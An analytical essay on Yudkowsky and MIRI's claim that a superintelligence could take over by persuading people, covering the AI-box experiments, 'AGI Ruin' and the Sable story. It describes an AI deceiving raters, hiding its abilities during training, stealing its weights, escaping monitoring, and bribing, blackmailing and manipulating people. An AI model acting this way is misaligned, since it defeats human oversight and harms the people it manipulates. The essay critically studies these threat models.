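# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI on superintelligent persuasion as a route to AI takeover

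## The AI-box experiments and what Yudkowsky claimed they showed

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and self-taught AI researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that an AI much smarter than people would, by default, destroy them. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is based in Berkeley, California. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of his arguments with the economist Robin Hanson, MIRI introduced him as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI", his name for AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. As part of his case, he holds that a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) could begin a takeover, gaining lasting power over humanity against its will, by persuading the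 people it talks to.

Yudkowsky developed the idea in response to a common proposal. Around 2000, people discussing advanced AI online often suggested keeping it in a "box", meaning isolated hardware from which it could affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text that its programmers read. The programmers could question the AI, study it and use its answers, and release it only once they trusted it, without first having to know how to build a trustworthy AI. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place, divides the problem into two questions: whether the builders can stop the AI from acting on the world directly, and whether they can stop it from convincing them to let it out.

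Yudkowsky thought people were the weak point in confining an AI. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to a mailing list, presents the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker insists that he can always say no. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI (Yudkowsky's early word for a superintelligence) would make him want to say yes, because humans are not secure. Yudkowsky made the same point twenty years later about the people who operate AI systems. Two earlier works of fiction, Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and Charles Stross's "Antibodies" (2000), also described superhuman AIs that subvert human minds.

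The idea that a superintelligent AI could take over through persuasion contains three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an AI could recruit helpers with pay, lies or a plausible story, as human fraudsters do. A stronger claim is that an AI would change minds more reliably than the best human persuaders. The strongest is that an AI could make a person do what it wants through text alone, even if that person was forewarned and resisting. The weakest claim could be enough for a disaster, since an AI with enough willing helpers might not need to control anyone's mind. But evidence that an AI could recruit helpers does little to support the strongest claim, which Yudkowsky set out to defend in 2002.

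### The protocol

In the experiment, two people talk in a private text chat. One plays the AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can decide to release it. They talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after playing twice. The only agreed rules in those first two games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum, although he says he voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both.

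Most of the rules exclude ways of winning or losing that have nothing to do with persuasion. The AI may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but the person playing the AI may not offer the other player real money, get somebody else to offer it, or threaten harm outside the game. The only real money at stake is the sum the AI player forfeits on losing, which gives the gatekeeper a reason only to refuse, so a win has to come from the conversation itself.

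The gatekeeper must decide voluntarily to release the AI, so an AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question. The AI player also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a Trojan horse, such as a blueprint for a nanotechnology device or a connection that can send requests to the internet, even though a real AI could use it to escape. *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating all around* describes a later game in which the AI player lost under this rule, although the gatekeeper had granted access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and allowed a release of nanobots into the atmosphere. In this respect the game is harder than a real escape. Yudkowsky excluded these easier routes because he wanted to know whether words can change what a person has resolved to do.

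The gatekeeper has to keep talking, because turning away from the screen for two hours would show only that people can decline to listen. The gatekeeper also cannot arrange to destroy the AI's hardware the moment it argues for its freedom. But within the conversation, the gatekeeper may resist in any way, including using bad logic, flatly refusing or dropping out of character.

Other rules let a human stand in for a mind with abilities no human has. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that it has provided one, and both players treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The AI player also supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs, even an inspection of the AI's source code, because Yudkowsky assumed the AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. These rules favor the AI player, because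 a gatekeeper in the game can never discover that the cure doesn't work, as a real one might.

Yudkowsky also specified a single gatekeeper with both the physical ability and the recognised right to release the AI. A real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but an experiment on that scenario would test lax security. The gatekeeper was not allowed to consult friends or make the AI talk to a committee, a safeguard that critics later stressed. Yudkowsky listed several committee versions as possible future tests and told readers interested in them to run the games themselves.

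The gatekeeper settles disputes over the rules and announces any release. A member of the mailing list objected that the AI player could lie about following the protocol. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the AI player could not cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that obtaining it "shows something in itself".

Finally, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained two days later that he did not want people to read a transcript and say they would not have fallen for it. He said that if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He added, apparently as a joke, that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password".

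### The games

Yudkowsky played the AI in five games and won three. In March 2002 he played against Nathan Russell for $10, and Russell released him. In July 2002 he played against David McFadzean for $20. McFadzean knew about Russell's defeat and did not regard it as proof of anything, yet he released Yudkowsky too. That game ran past the minimum time because McFadzean chose to keep listening. Yudkowsky estimated that it lasted about four hours.

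The other three games became widely known through Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), an essay on how to attack problems that look unsolvable. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could talk his way out. They seemed to him more curious than sincerely certain that no AI could persuade them, so playing them departed from his policy of playing only against people who advocated boxing. The money tempted him, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose it. Carl Shulman released him, but Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky then stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

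Others have since played the game, with mixed results. Justin Corwin played 26 games as the AI, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself, and according to LessWrong he won many but not all of them. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper in September 2013, under modified rules. A third person read the log of the AI win and confirmed that both players had followed the rules, which is more outside checking than any of Yudkowsky's games received. By the end of that year Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, won as the AI against a gatekeeper who had put the chance of losing at zero. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game, in which the AI player beat the forum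 user Datawitch after about four hours with no money at stake.

No one knows how often the AI player wins. Tuxedage called such wins the exception among the many games people had played. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says the AI player "seems to win about half the time" and treats this as surprising, since the gatekeeper only has to refuse for a few hours. Players don't have to report their games, and a commenter on Datawitch's account suspected that gatekeepers who win as expected rarely report it. Another commenter there mentioned winning easily as gatekeeper around 2015.

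### What Yudkowsky claimed

In July 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that people kept proposing to hold an AI until it convinced them that it was Friendly. When he told them that it could "hack into the surrounding humans mentally", they answered that they could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to move them. He wrote that the experiment was meant to show that they were wrong. On the same day he argued that proposals for larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, were moot if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in.

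Yudkowsky's reasoning, given in the 2008 essay, is that someone's failure to think of an argument that would change their mind does not show that no such argument exists. He also denied having used any "super-clever special trick". He wrote that he had not bribed the other player or broken the spirit of the rules, and that he had won "the hard way".

The point about imagination is right, and it doesn't depend on the experiments. A person's failure to think of a persuasive argument is weak evidence about what a far better thinker could find. This leaves open the possibility of a winning argument, but it gives no reason to think that one exists for every gatekeeper, and for some imaginable gatekeepers none does. One reader of *Shut up and do the impossible!* observed that nobody could win against a rock left sitting on the button that keeps the AI in. A person who has decided to answer every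 message with the same refusal resembles that rock, though how long a human could keep refusing a superintelligence is an empirical question.

The games were supposed to supply empirical evidence, and Yudkowsky was more careful about the results on his own page than in his messages to the list. He called them "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide, based on their own philosophy of science, whether that is better than no evidence.

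### Objections to the design

Five games are too few to estimate reliably how often persuasion would work, or on whom. Three wins in five are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between roughly 15% and 95%, even on the charitable assumption that the gatekeepers were a random sample. But a single genuine counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nobody who has firmly resolved to refuse can be persuaded.

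Whether the wins were counterexamples depends on how firmly the gatekeepers had resolved to keep the AI in. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, raised this with Yudkowsky within days of the announcement. The gatekeepers had declared themselves committed, but Finney asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed a public interview with each gatekeeper beforehand, so that outsiders could judge their resolve. Yudkowsky found the point very interesting and promised to suggest such interviews the next time.

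The players also came from a small, unusual community that was already interested in the dangers of AI and prided itself on following arguments where they lead. A commenter on Tuxedage's report wondered whether people there release the AI because they take arguments too seriously, a weakness most people don't share. This objection is weaker than it seems, since the people guarding a real boxed AI might well come from much the same circles.

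Secrecy is a more serious problem, because without a transcript an outsider cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave in or agreed to report a release for some other reason. Readers of the 2008 essay soon suggested that a gatekeeper might let the AI out because news of an escape would make the public take the danger more seriously. They disagreed about whether using this argument would break the rule against real-world considerations, since the AI player would be pointing out a consequence and not offering a payment. Yudkowsky's assurance that he kept to the spirit of the game counts against the theory but does not rule it out. The same is true of his early policy of playing only against people who believed in boxing, who would have had no reason to send that warning unless he changed their minds first. His remark about consent does not help much either. A gatekeeper who falsifies a result for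 the public good has been persuaded, but knows all along that no dangerous machine is involved, and a real AI in a real box could not use the same appeal.

Publication also turned out less badly than Yudkowsky had feared. Pinkgothic released most of the log of the 2015 game with the gatekeeper's consent. One reader responded as Yudkowsky had predicted, writing that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, but thought the log showed very convincingly what would happen with a real boxed AI. Another still could not believe the result but accepted that it seemed to be real, which they had not accepted about the secret games.

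The stakes may also have affected the results. Every gatekeeper knew that no real AI would go free, and in the two games of 2002 a release meant giving up only $10 or $20. Yudkowsky won both of those games and lost two of the three in which the gatekeeper stood to lose thousands. The pattern is suggestive, but if his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, they would have included both low-stakes games 30% of the time. Shulman's case strengthens the suspicion. He went into his game intending to be indifferent to the money because he was interested in Yudkowsky's methods, and he came to believe that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a serious outside motive to win. Some sceptics have offered to test this. A commenter on Datawitch's account proposed to play gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept.

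Low stakes distort the game in both directions. A real gatekeeper would have much more to fear from releasing the AI, but also much more to hope for, because a real AI could offer actual cures, while the person playing the AI can only pretend to have them.

### How far the results go

Defenders of the experiment reply that a human won within hours by typing, so a superintelligence with more skill and more time should do better. Datawitch, who lost in about four hours, asked readers to imagine guarding a superintelligence in eight-hour shifts, every day. A much better persuader could presumably persuade any gatekeeper who lost to an ordinary human, but that tells us little about Wallace and Alex, who had money at risk and kept refusing. Greater intelligence might have persuaded them, or no argument might have worked, and a game between two humans can't show which.

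Of the three claims, the results best fit the one that an AI could recruit helpers, since people who had announced that they would never yield yielded after nothing more than conversation. But the games add little to what the long history of fraud already shows, and their rules excluded payment, one of the main ways to recruit people. The games provide no evidence about superhuman persuasion, because no player was superhuman and nobody compared the players with the best human persuaders.

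The AI-box experiments provide a little evidence for the claim Yudkowsky had in view, that a mind can be controlled through text. If the reports are honest, people who have been forewarned and have resolved not to give in can still be persuaded, at least when little is at stake. This seriously weakens the case for relying on a gatekeeper's confidence in their own stubbornness to keep a superintelligence safe. But the experiments fall well short of showing that a superintelligence could persuade any gatekeeper who was seriously trying to resist. Shulman, who did let Yudkowsky out, continued to favour boxing as a low-effort precaution, likely to work best against AIs only modestly smarter than people.

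## Why a smarter mind could control people: "That Alien Message" and "AGI Ruin"

A game between two humans cannot show what a much smarter mind could do to a person, so Yudkowsky also made theoretical arguments. *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary in the middle, puts the reader in the position of the boxed AI. *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI hosts on its website, is a numbered list of his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's) to kill everyone. Several of those reasons depend on how easily people can be influenced.

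### Humanity in the box

The story takes place on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on today's IQ scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin changing brightness, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The changes look synchronized only from Earth. Since each star becomes either brighter or dimmer, the sequence can be read as binary code.

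Within five hours, researchers notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and that the sequence almost repeats after 16,384 bits, as neighboring rows of a picture would. The flickering stops after 256 rows of 512 groups. The 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256) form a single still image, which takes about 48.5 days to arrive at one bit a second.

Ten years pass before the next image, and by then two theories remain. The picture either shows objects in five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit known data, bright students who have never seen the image study its first 32 rows and try to predict the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second image rule out the leading automaton theories. The third image gives information about acceleration, and the fifth, forty years after the first, looks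 almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Persuasion enters the story thousands of years later. The images now show creatures using tentacles to move objects and make signs, apparently to teach humanity the word "rock". Humans conclude that the senders have badly underestimated them and are not very bright, and that humanity's universe is a simulation running on an alien computer. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved, guess how they think, and plan how to talk them into opening the box. The plan requires humans to pretend to be stupid. Another million years pass before the aliens explain how to send a reply, and by then most people are in cryonic suspension while a crew of nine geniuses runs the planet.

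For the aliens, three days pass between their first message and the humans' escape. In about thirty alien minutes, the humans learn the aliens' psychology and persuade them to grant access to the alien internet. Five minutes later, the humans have worked out the network's protocols and started breaking into its computers. They read the aliens' physics papers, solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and send disguised orders to laboratories. Then they find an unsuspecting alien, give it a plausible story and the equivalent of a million dollars in counterfeit money, and ask it to mix some vials that arrived in the mail. The contents assemble themselves into nanomachines that finally let the humans act in the alien world.

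Those three days last half a billion years on Earth, so the humans live about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. Thirty alien minutes are about 3.5 million human years. One image every ten human years is one frame about every 0.005 alien seconds, so the aliens may have been playing their pupil a video.

### What Yudkowsky argues and what he assumes

The humans in the story stand for the AI and the aliens for the people who built it. Yudkowsky chose to make the humans enormously faster than the aliens and also smarter, suggesting that the aliens' Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates. He also gave humanity a universe of its own to learn from and the discipline to keep a secret for a million years. With those advantages an escape is hardly surprising, but the story is not evidence that a real AI would have them. One reader complained in 2008 that the moral seemed to be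 not to build something absurdly powerful and then ignore it. Another replied, correctly, that the danger of an extreme case does not make milder cases safe.

"That Alien Message" also assumes that the aliens are inexperienced. They seem never to have dealt with a boxed civilization before, but the builders of a superintelligence will probably have run many weaker AIs first and may have caught some of them cheating.

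Yudkowsky also assumes that the persuasion succeeds. He covers it in part of a sentence and never tells the reader what the humans said, just as he never told outsiders what he said in his AI-box games. The humans' requests are also fairly modest. The aliens, whom nobody has warned, give network access to an apparently slow pupil, which would not have counted as a release under the AI-box rules. The alien with the vials acts for money and believes a lie. In both episodes the humans recruit helpers and never control a mind that is trying to refuse, so the episodes illustrate only the weakest of the three claims about persuasion.

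Yudkowsky does argue for one premise of the plot, that a very smart mind can learn a great deal through a narrow channel. If he is right, builders cannot keep an AI from learning about them just by limiting what it sees.

### How much a little data can reveal

Yudkowsky agrees with the sometimes-raised objection that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce. The limit he gives is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose hypotheses holding a share p of the probability predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. Seeing a 1 eliminates the share 1 − p, and seeing a 0 eliminates the share p. The expected share eliminated is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. At one halving per bit, thirty bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a billion, and the first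 alien image contains more than four million bits.

The number of useful bits is smaller, because the alien images are very repetitive and a repetitive message holds no more information than its compressed form. Yudkowsky adds that an observer can learn nothing about a quantity from a bit that has no correlation with it. He still thinks the limit on what can be learned from data is far above anything human scientists achieve. For comparison, he uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of reasoning that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates them all as data arrive. In point 1 of the 2022 list, he again describes the theoretical bounds as very high.

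Solomonoff induction, however, would need infinite computing power. Even though the data may contain enough information to identify the truth, a real mind must find the right hypothesis with limited computing power. The humans in the story have millions of years to search, so they hardly face this difficulty.

In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, a superintelligence watches a falling apple through a webcam and, by the third frame, has thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation. In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate who works in computational physics, argued that this is wrong or at least misleading. Two 0.1 kg apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. The camera would show both apples accelerating downward at the same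 rate and not toward each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the AI would have to suppose that there is an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A constant downward force would explain the same frames more simply. Longer footage would add little, because once the AI has worked out that the apple accelerates steadily, new frames mostly repeat the same information.

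Yudkowsky's claim is more modest than the one titotal attacks. He wrote that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, and some of his defenders add that its equations may look simple to a mind fluent in the mathematics. But an AI that merely has the right theory somewhere on a long list cannot do much with it. titotal also concludes, more generally, that deductions require suitable observations and that intelligence cannot make up for missing ones. That conclusion does not depend on how one reads Yudkowsky's passage. titotal concedes in the same post that a real AI would have far more to work with than a few frames.

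In 2008, readers of the story had raised a similar objection about manipulation. Marcello listed what an AI might learn from a video of a falling rock, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and the colors its makers can see, and thought that these facts would reveal a lot about human psychology. Nick replied that such clues "radically underdetermine manipulation strategies", because creatures that breathe oxygen and see three primary colors could still have many different psychologies, unless evolution nearly always arrives at the same kind of mind. A third reader pointed out that the scientists in the story can interpret the images only because they grew up in a rich world of their own.

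This objection is strong against the early part of the story, in which psychologists plan their approach after watching aliens move rocks. It is much weaker against current AI, because language models learn from a huge amount of human writing. Yudkowsky gives this reply himself in a note to point 10 of the list, where he says that in the real world somebody will have trained the system on terabytes of internet text.

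An AI could learn a great deal about how people persuade one another from human writing, which includes many frauds, negotiations, sermons and love letters. That writing contains much less evidence about how people would respond to messages unlike any a human has written. A method for controlling a resisting mind, if one exists, would probably involve such messages. An AI could gather the missing evidence by experimenting on the people it talks to, but failed experiments might alert them.

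### Hired helpers and fooled raters

Yudkowsky called *AGI Ruin* a "poorly organized list of individual rants" in its original preface, and the points that involve people are scattered through it. Some of these points require an AI to do only what human criminals already do.

Point 2 is of this kind. Yudkowsky describes how an AI with internet access could email DNA sequences to firms that make the corresponding proteins, then bribe or persuade someone who has no idea an AI is involved to mix them in a beaker. The mixture would form a tiny factory for building more advanced machines. This scenario is an Earth version of the 2008 story's ending, and it requires only the weakest claim. In point 3(b), he also imagines an AI paying a human to combine the ingredients.

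The human part of this plan is the easiest to believe, because people do odd jobs for strangers every day. It is far less certain that anyone could design such a factory and get it to work without many failed attempts. Yudkowsky notes that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he hears this less often since DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes. But predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a self-assembling factory.

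A reader of the 2008 story suggested blocking this route by tracking chemists with radio tags, X-raying mail and guarding agar (the jelly laboratories use to grow bacteria) as strictly as plutonium. Another reader replied that guarding agar that strictly would end almost all research on bacteria. Such supervision could make helpers harder to use, but it would have to cover every dangerous thing a helper might do, and builders may not know what those things are.

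The people who help an AI need not be fooled, either. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight of the company's safety researchers gave their views on Yudkowsky's list, and point 2 was among those with the most agreement. One researcher thought a text channel would probably be enough for a takeover if the AI advised many people who tended to defer to it and nobody supervised it carefully, but doubted the mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind.

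Points 18 and 20 of "AGI Ruin" concern the people who help train an AI. Developers often have human raters score a model's answers, then adjust the model to earn higher scores. In point 18 Yudkowsky observes that a high score does not prove that an answer was good, because a model can also earn one by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the raters. In point 20 he adds that raters make systematic mistakes. If they tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a model that learns to predict their scores perfectly will have learned this weakness too, and it can get the highest scores only by exploiting it.

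These two points explain why an AI would become skilled at manipulation, which the story does not. The skill could develop without the developers intending it or the AI planning to escape. It is closest to ordinary deception, although extensive training on ratings could perhaps push it past the best human persuaders, as the middle claim holds. Ratings give a model little practice at overcoming determined refusal, because raters have no particular reason to resist. One of the DeepMind researchers called point 20 misleading and hoped that developers could make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model could not easily exploit mistakes in the oversight.

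### People as machinery

Elsewhere in the list Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim, that an AI could control a mind through text. In point 3 he describes systems so dangerous that developers would have to get them right on the first try. One of these, in 3(d), is smart enough to "treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has a two-way channel of any kind to them. A machine does whatever its controls make it do, so the phrase implies that resistance would be useless. But in 3(d) Yudkowsky says only that such a system would be dangerous, and does not argue that anyone could build it.

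Point 10 is mainly about training. Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot make an AI safe by running a lethally dangerous version and correcting it whenever it kills, deceives or corrupts its operators. He says they have to train it in safer conditions and hope its good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. One DeepMind researcher disagreed, asking why developers could not train for the behavior they want in the dangerous conditions.

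In the note about internet text, Yudkowsky goes further than in 3(d) by dropping the two-way channel. He thinks an AI much smarter than people probably only needs to produce outputs "that humans look at". This could mean that the words might change the person who reads them, which would be control through text. It could also mean that the person might use the output, for instance by running a program or building a device, without knowing everything it does. Yudkowsky argues in points 28 to 30 that people could not reliably check such outputs. The second possibility is easier to believe, since the AI would only have to hide a flaw in something people wanted.

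In point 14, Yudkowsky writes that an AI would not seriously consider whether to "brain-level-persuade the operators", or to escape by some other means, until it expected to win. He does not define the phrase, though it suggests something beyond good arguments. If he is right, safety tests on weaker systems might reveal nothing. The claim is also difficult to test, because weaker systems would show no such behavior whether or not it was true.

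Abilities are easier to test than intentions. Researchers can ask a model to persuade people and measure how well it does, without waiting for it to try on its own. Yudkowsky argues in point 31 that an AI could conceal how smart it is, as the humans in his story do, so even these tests could mislead researchers. Two of the DeepMind researchers mostly agreed with point 14 but thought people could study similar problems in safe settings first. In a later follow-up, the survey's organizer wrote that models' ability to manipulate people seemed so far to lag a little behind their usefulness for safety research, and that this could change.

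### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's main argument that control through text is possible is in point 36 of "AGI Ruin". He writes that someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because it relies on laws of physics that were unknown at the time. People today understand the human brain poorly, and it is subject to optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and mania. Yudkowsky infers that a person facing a superintelligence should expect to lose to "magic", meaning a strategy that works for reasons the person could not explain even after seeing it. He concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak AIs.

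An earlier version of the argument appears on Arbital, an explanatory website where Yudkowsky wrote many pages about AI. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) contrasts such cases with tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly. *Rich domain*, a companion page, calls a domain rich if people cannot search through all the best strategies and cannot easily prove that a given outcome is impossible. It places the human brain between real-world tic-tac-toe and the internet.

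A game played in the real world offers options that are missing from its rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win at chess, including choosing a move likely to fool the particular opponent, bribing them with candy, and drugging them.

Much of this reasoning is sound. The brain did not evolve under attack from superintelligent adversaries, and nobody can list all the ways to influence it. Some effects persist even when people know about them. For example, a person who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer. It is reasonable to expect that an AI far better than us at influencing people would find methods we did not foresee.

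But people cannot tell which surprises are possible in a field they do not understand. A thirteenth-century scholar who knew too little physics to understand an air conditioner also knew too little to see why a perpetual motion machine could never work, so both might have seemed possible. Yudkowsky's analogy is persuasive partly because he chose a device that turned out to work. Whether any text can make a resisting person obey depends on facts about the brain, and people who do not know those facts cannot assume that such a text is possible.

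The phenomena he lists do not prove that a smarter mind could control people. Afterimages and most optical illusions require particular lights or pictures, and they change what people see more than what they choose to do. Someone who misjudges the lengths of two lines can still trust a ruler. Hypnosis generally depends on a cooperative subject. Psychosis and mania show that minds can go badly wrong, but not that someone else can use words to steer a person toward an action of the speaker's choosing.

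Controlling people is also hard to do reliably. An air conditioner works in any house because the physics is the same everywhere, but a message's effect depends on the reader's memories, beliefs and mood. An AI might therefore need a different method for each person, with little chance to rehearse. But an AI that talked to many people could practice on them, and it might need to succeed with only one operator.

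A gatekeeper could make the contest more like tic-tac-toe by flatly refusing, but would have to keep refusing with the same poorly understood brain.

Point 36 is therefore much better as a warning than as a prediction. Anyone who plans to keep a superintelligence in a box needs good reason to believe that its operators will resist it, and nobody understands the brain well enough to have such a reason. But the analogy provides no evidence that a method of control exists, so it doesn't support the prediction that a superintelligence could control any operator through text.

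Point 36 was also among those with the most agreement in the DeepMind survey, but some of the researchers judged the points from short summaries. The summary of point 36 mentioned only that people can contain relatively weak AIs and that human operators are not secure. A researcher could agree with that just because operators sometimes take bribes.

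## Manipulation of people in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", addresses how a program with no hands could do that, according to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6*. Much of the answer is that the AI would use people. Chapters 7 to 9 tell a story in which an AI called Sable does so.

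### Paying people and finding their weak points

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might begin by paying people to act for it, or by blackmailing them with stolen secrets. It could also hack critical infrastructure and, in time, control robots and other machinery directly. People would therefore be most useful to it early on, before it had machines to replace them.

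The real example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is Truth Terminal, a language model with its own account on the social network X. It asked its audience for money to rent a server, and by the time the book came out it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that people will knowingly give money to a program. It is weaker evidence that an AI could build such a fortune unaided, because Truth Terminal's human creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the account, and most of the value came from a surge in the price of a joke cryptocurrency that admirers had sent it. An AI in hiding would also lack the publicity that attracted those admirers.

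Chapter 6 also develops the argument of point 36 of "AGI Ruin", that the human mind may have undiscovered weaknesses. Yudkowsky and Soares add a precedent, saying that researchers have used their knowledge of how the brain processes vision to design illusions that nobody could have produced fifty years earlier, except by an unlikely accident. MIRI's *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions* gives examples. The "curvature blindness" illusion of about 2017, in which smooth waves look like zigzags, was derived from first principles, not found by chance. In 2022 Bruno Laeng and colleagues showed people a still picture of a black hole that seems to expand, and the viewers' pupils widened as if they were about to enter a dark space. Other experiments suggest that a picture can become practically invisible if it is flashed at the low point of a rhythm in the viewer's brain activity.

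This is a stronger argument than the one about the air conditioner, because it shows that a better theory of one part of the brain did lead to effects nobody had known about. The widening of the viewer's pupils is also involuntary. But the new illusions, like the older ones, affect what people see more than what they do, and an AI confined to text could not produce them. Many current systems can speak and produce images, so that limit matters less than it did in 2002.

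### How Sable uses people

Sable begins by deceiving its operators. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI) to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable knows that Galvanic will afterwards train it to repeat whatever thinking led to success, so it repeats certain thoughts while it proves some modest theorems. It avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that was still open when the book appeared, because that would attract too much attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and carry out their usual training, without Sable having to persuade them. As a result, later copies of Sable coordinate with one another and hide their abilities.

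Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. Sable steals its own weights, the eight terabytes of numbers that make up the model, perhaps by exploiting corporate spies. It gets 2,000 GPUs through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity, so one copy can run unmonitored and direct the others. Next it secretly replaces a smaller model, Sable-mini, with one of its own design. When Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public, Sable can keep a file on every person on Earth and decide how to manipulate each of them.

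Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend isolated people, swindle vulnerable ones and earn wages as remote freelancers, using generated video to pass job interviews. Human proxies serve as the public face of its social media accounts, and another intermediary helps it keep advanced robots in a remote barn. It influences lobbyists and supplies criminal organizations with sophisticated tools. It bribes researchers and funds questionable labs abroad to get access to biological laboratories. After another three months, it focuses mainly on rival AI developers, creating scandals and turning researchers against their employers so that no competing AI catches up.

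Most of this is ordinary crime or recruiting of helpers. Fraudsters already run romance scams and bribe insiders, and North Korean programmers have obtained remote jobs at American companies under false identities. Sable's advantage is that it can do all of these things at once, in many copies that don't fight over the money. Even so, it has to keep thousands of deceptions going for at least five months without any of them leading investigators back to it, which takes more skill than any single fraud and also requires inattentive opponents.

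Sable designs a contagious virus that causes cancer, and the virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The police arrest a researcher, who says his AI suggested the work as a way to cure diseases, although the logs show the model repeatedly warning him against it. The virus spreads because somebody monitoring security is distracted, because neighbors play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, and because the researcher puts his symptoms down to stress. Either Sable was lucky, or it planned each of these events and can predict individuals far better than any human con artist.

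After the outbreak, Sable hardly needs to persuade anyone. The virus causes twelve types of cancer, and the few drugs available treat only eight of them. Sable-mini can study a patient's genome for an hour and propose a personal cure, so humanity devotes every GPU in the world to running it. A tenth of the population is dead within six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Leaders and the public give Sable what it wants because they are desperate for the cures, and they might well do so even if it were unpersuasive.

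Sable never makes a forewarned, resisting person obey it through words in this sequence. It becomes a superintelligence only in chapter 9, three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, and by then it has robots and soon no longer needs people. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares meant to show that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity. The part of the plot that involves people therefore depends mainly on the weakest of the three claims about persuasion, applied by many copies of Sable, and partly on the middle one.

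### What the authors claim for the story

In a coda, Yudkowsky and Soares call the details of Sable's methods illustrations and say that only the ending is a prediction. They compare this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where it is easy to foresee that Stockfish will win but nobody can foresee its moves. MIRI's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. They could have skipped from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9 by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, in which case Sable would hardly have had to manipulate anyone.

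Having many options does help an attacker. If Sable had ten independent ways of getting a laboratory to work for it, each with a one-in-five chance of success, at least one would succeed about 89% of the time. But Sable's options are not independent, because they all require that nobody notices what it is doing. A single bribed researcher who went to the police could expose several of them. Sable does face some difficulty of this kind in the story, since it cannot reach a few military AI laboratories on isolated networks, but readers cannot tell from the story how likely exposure would be.

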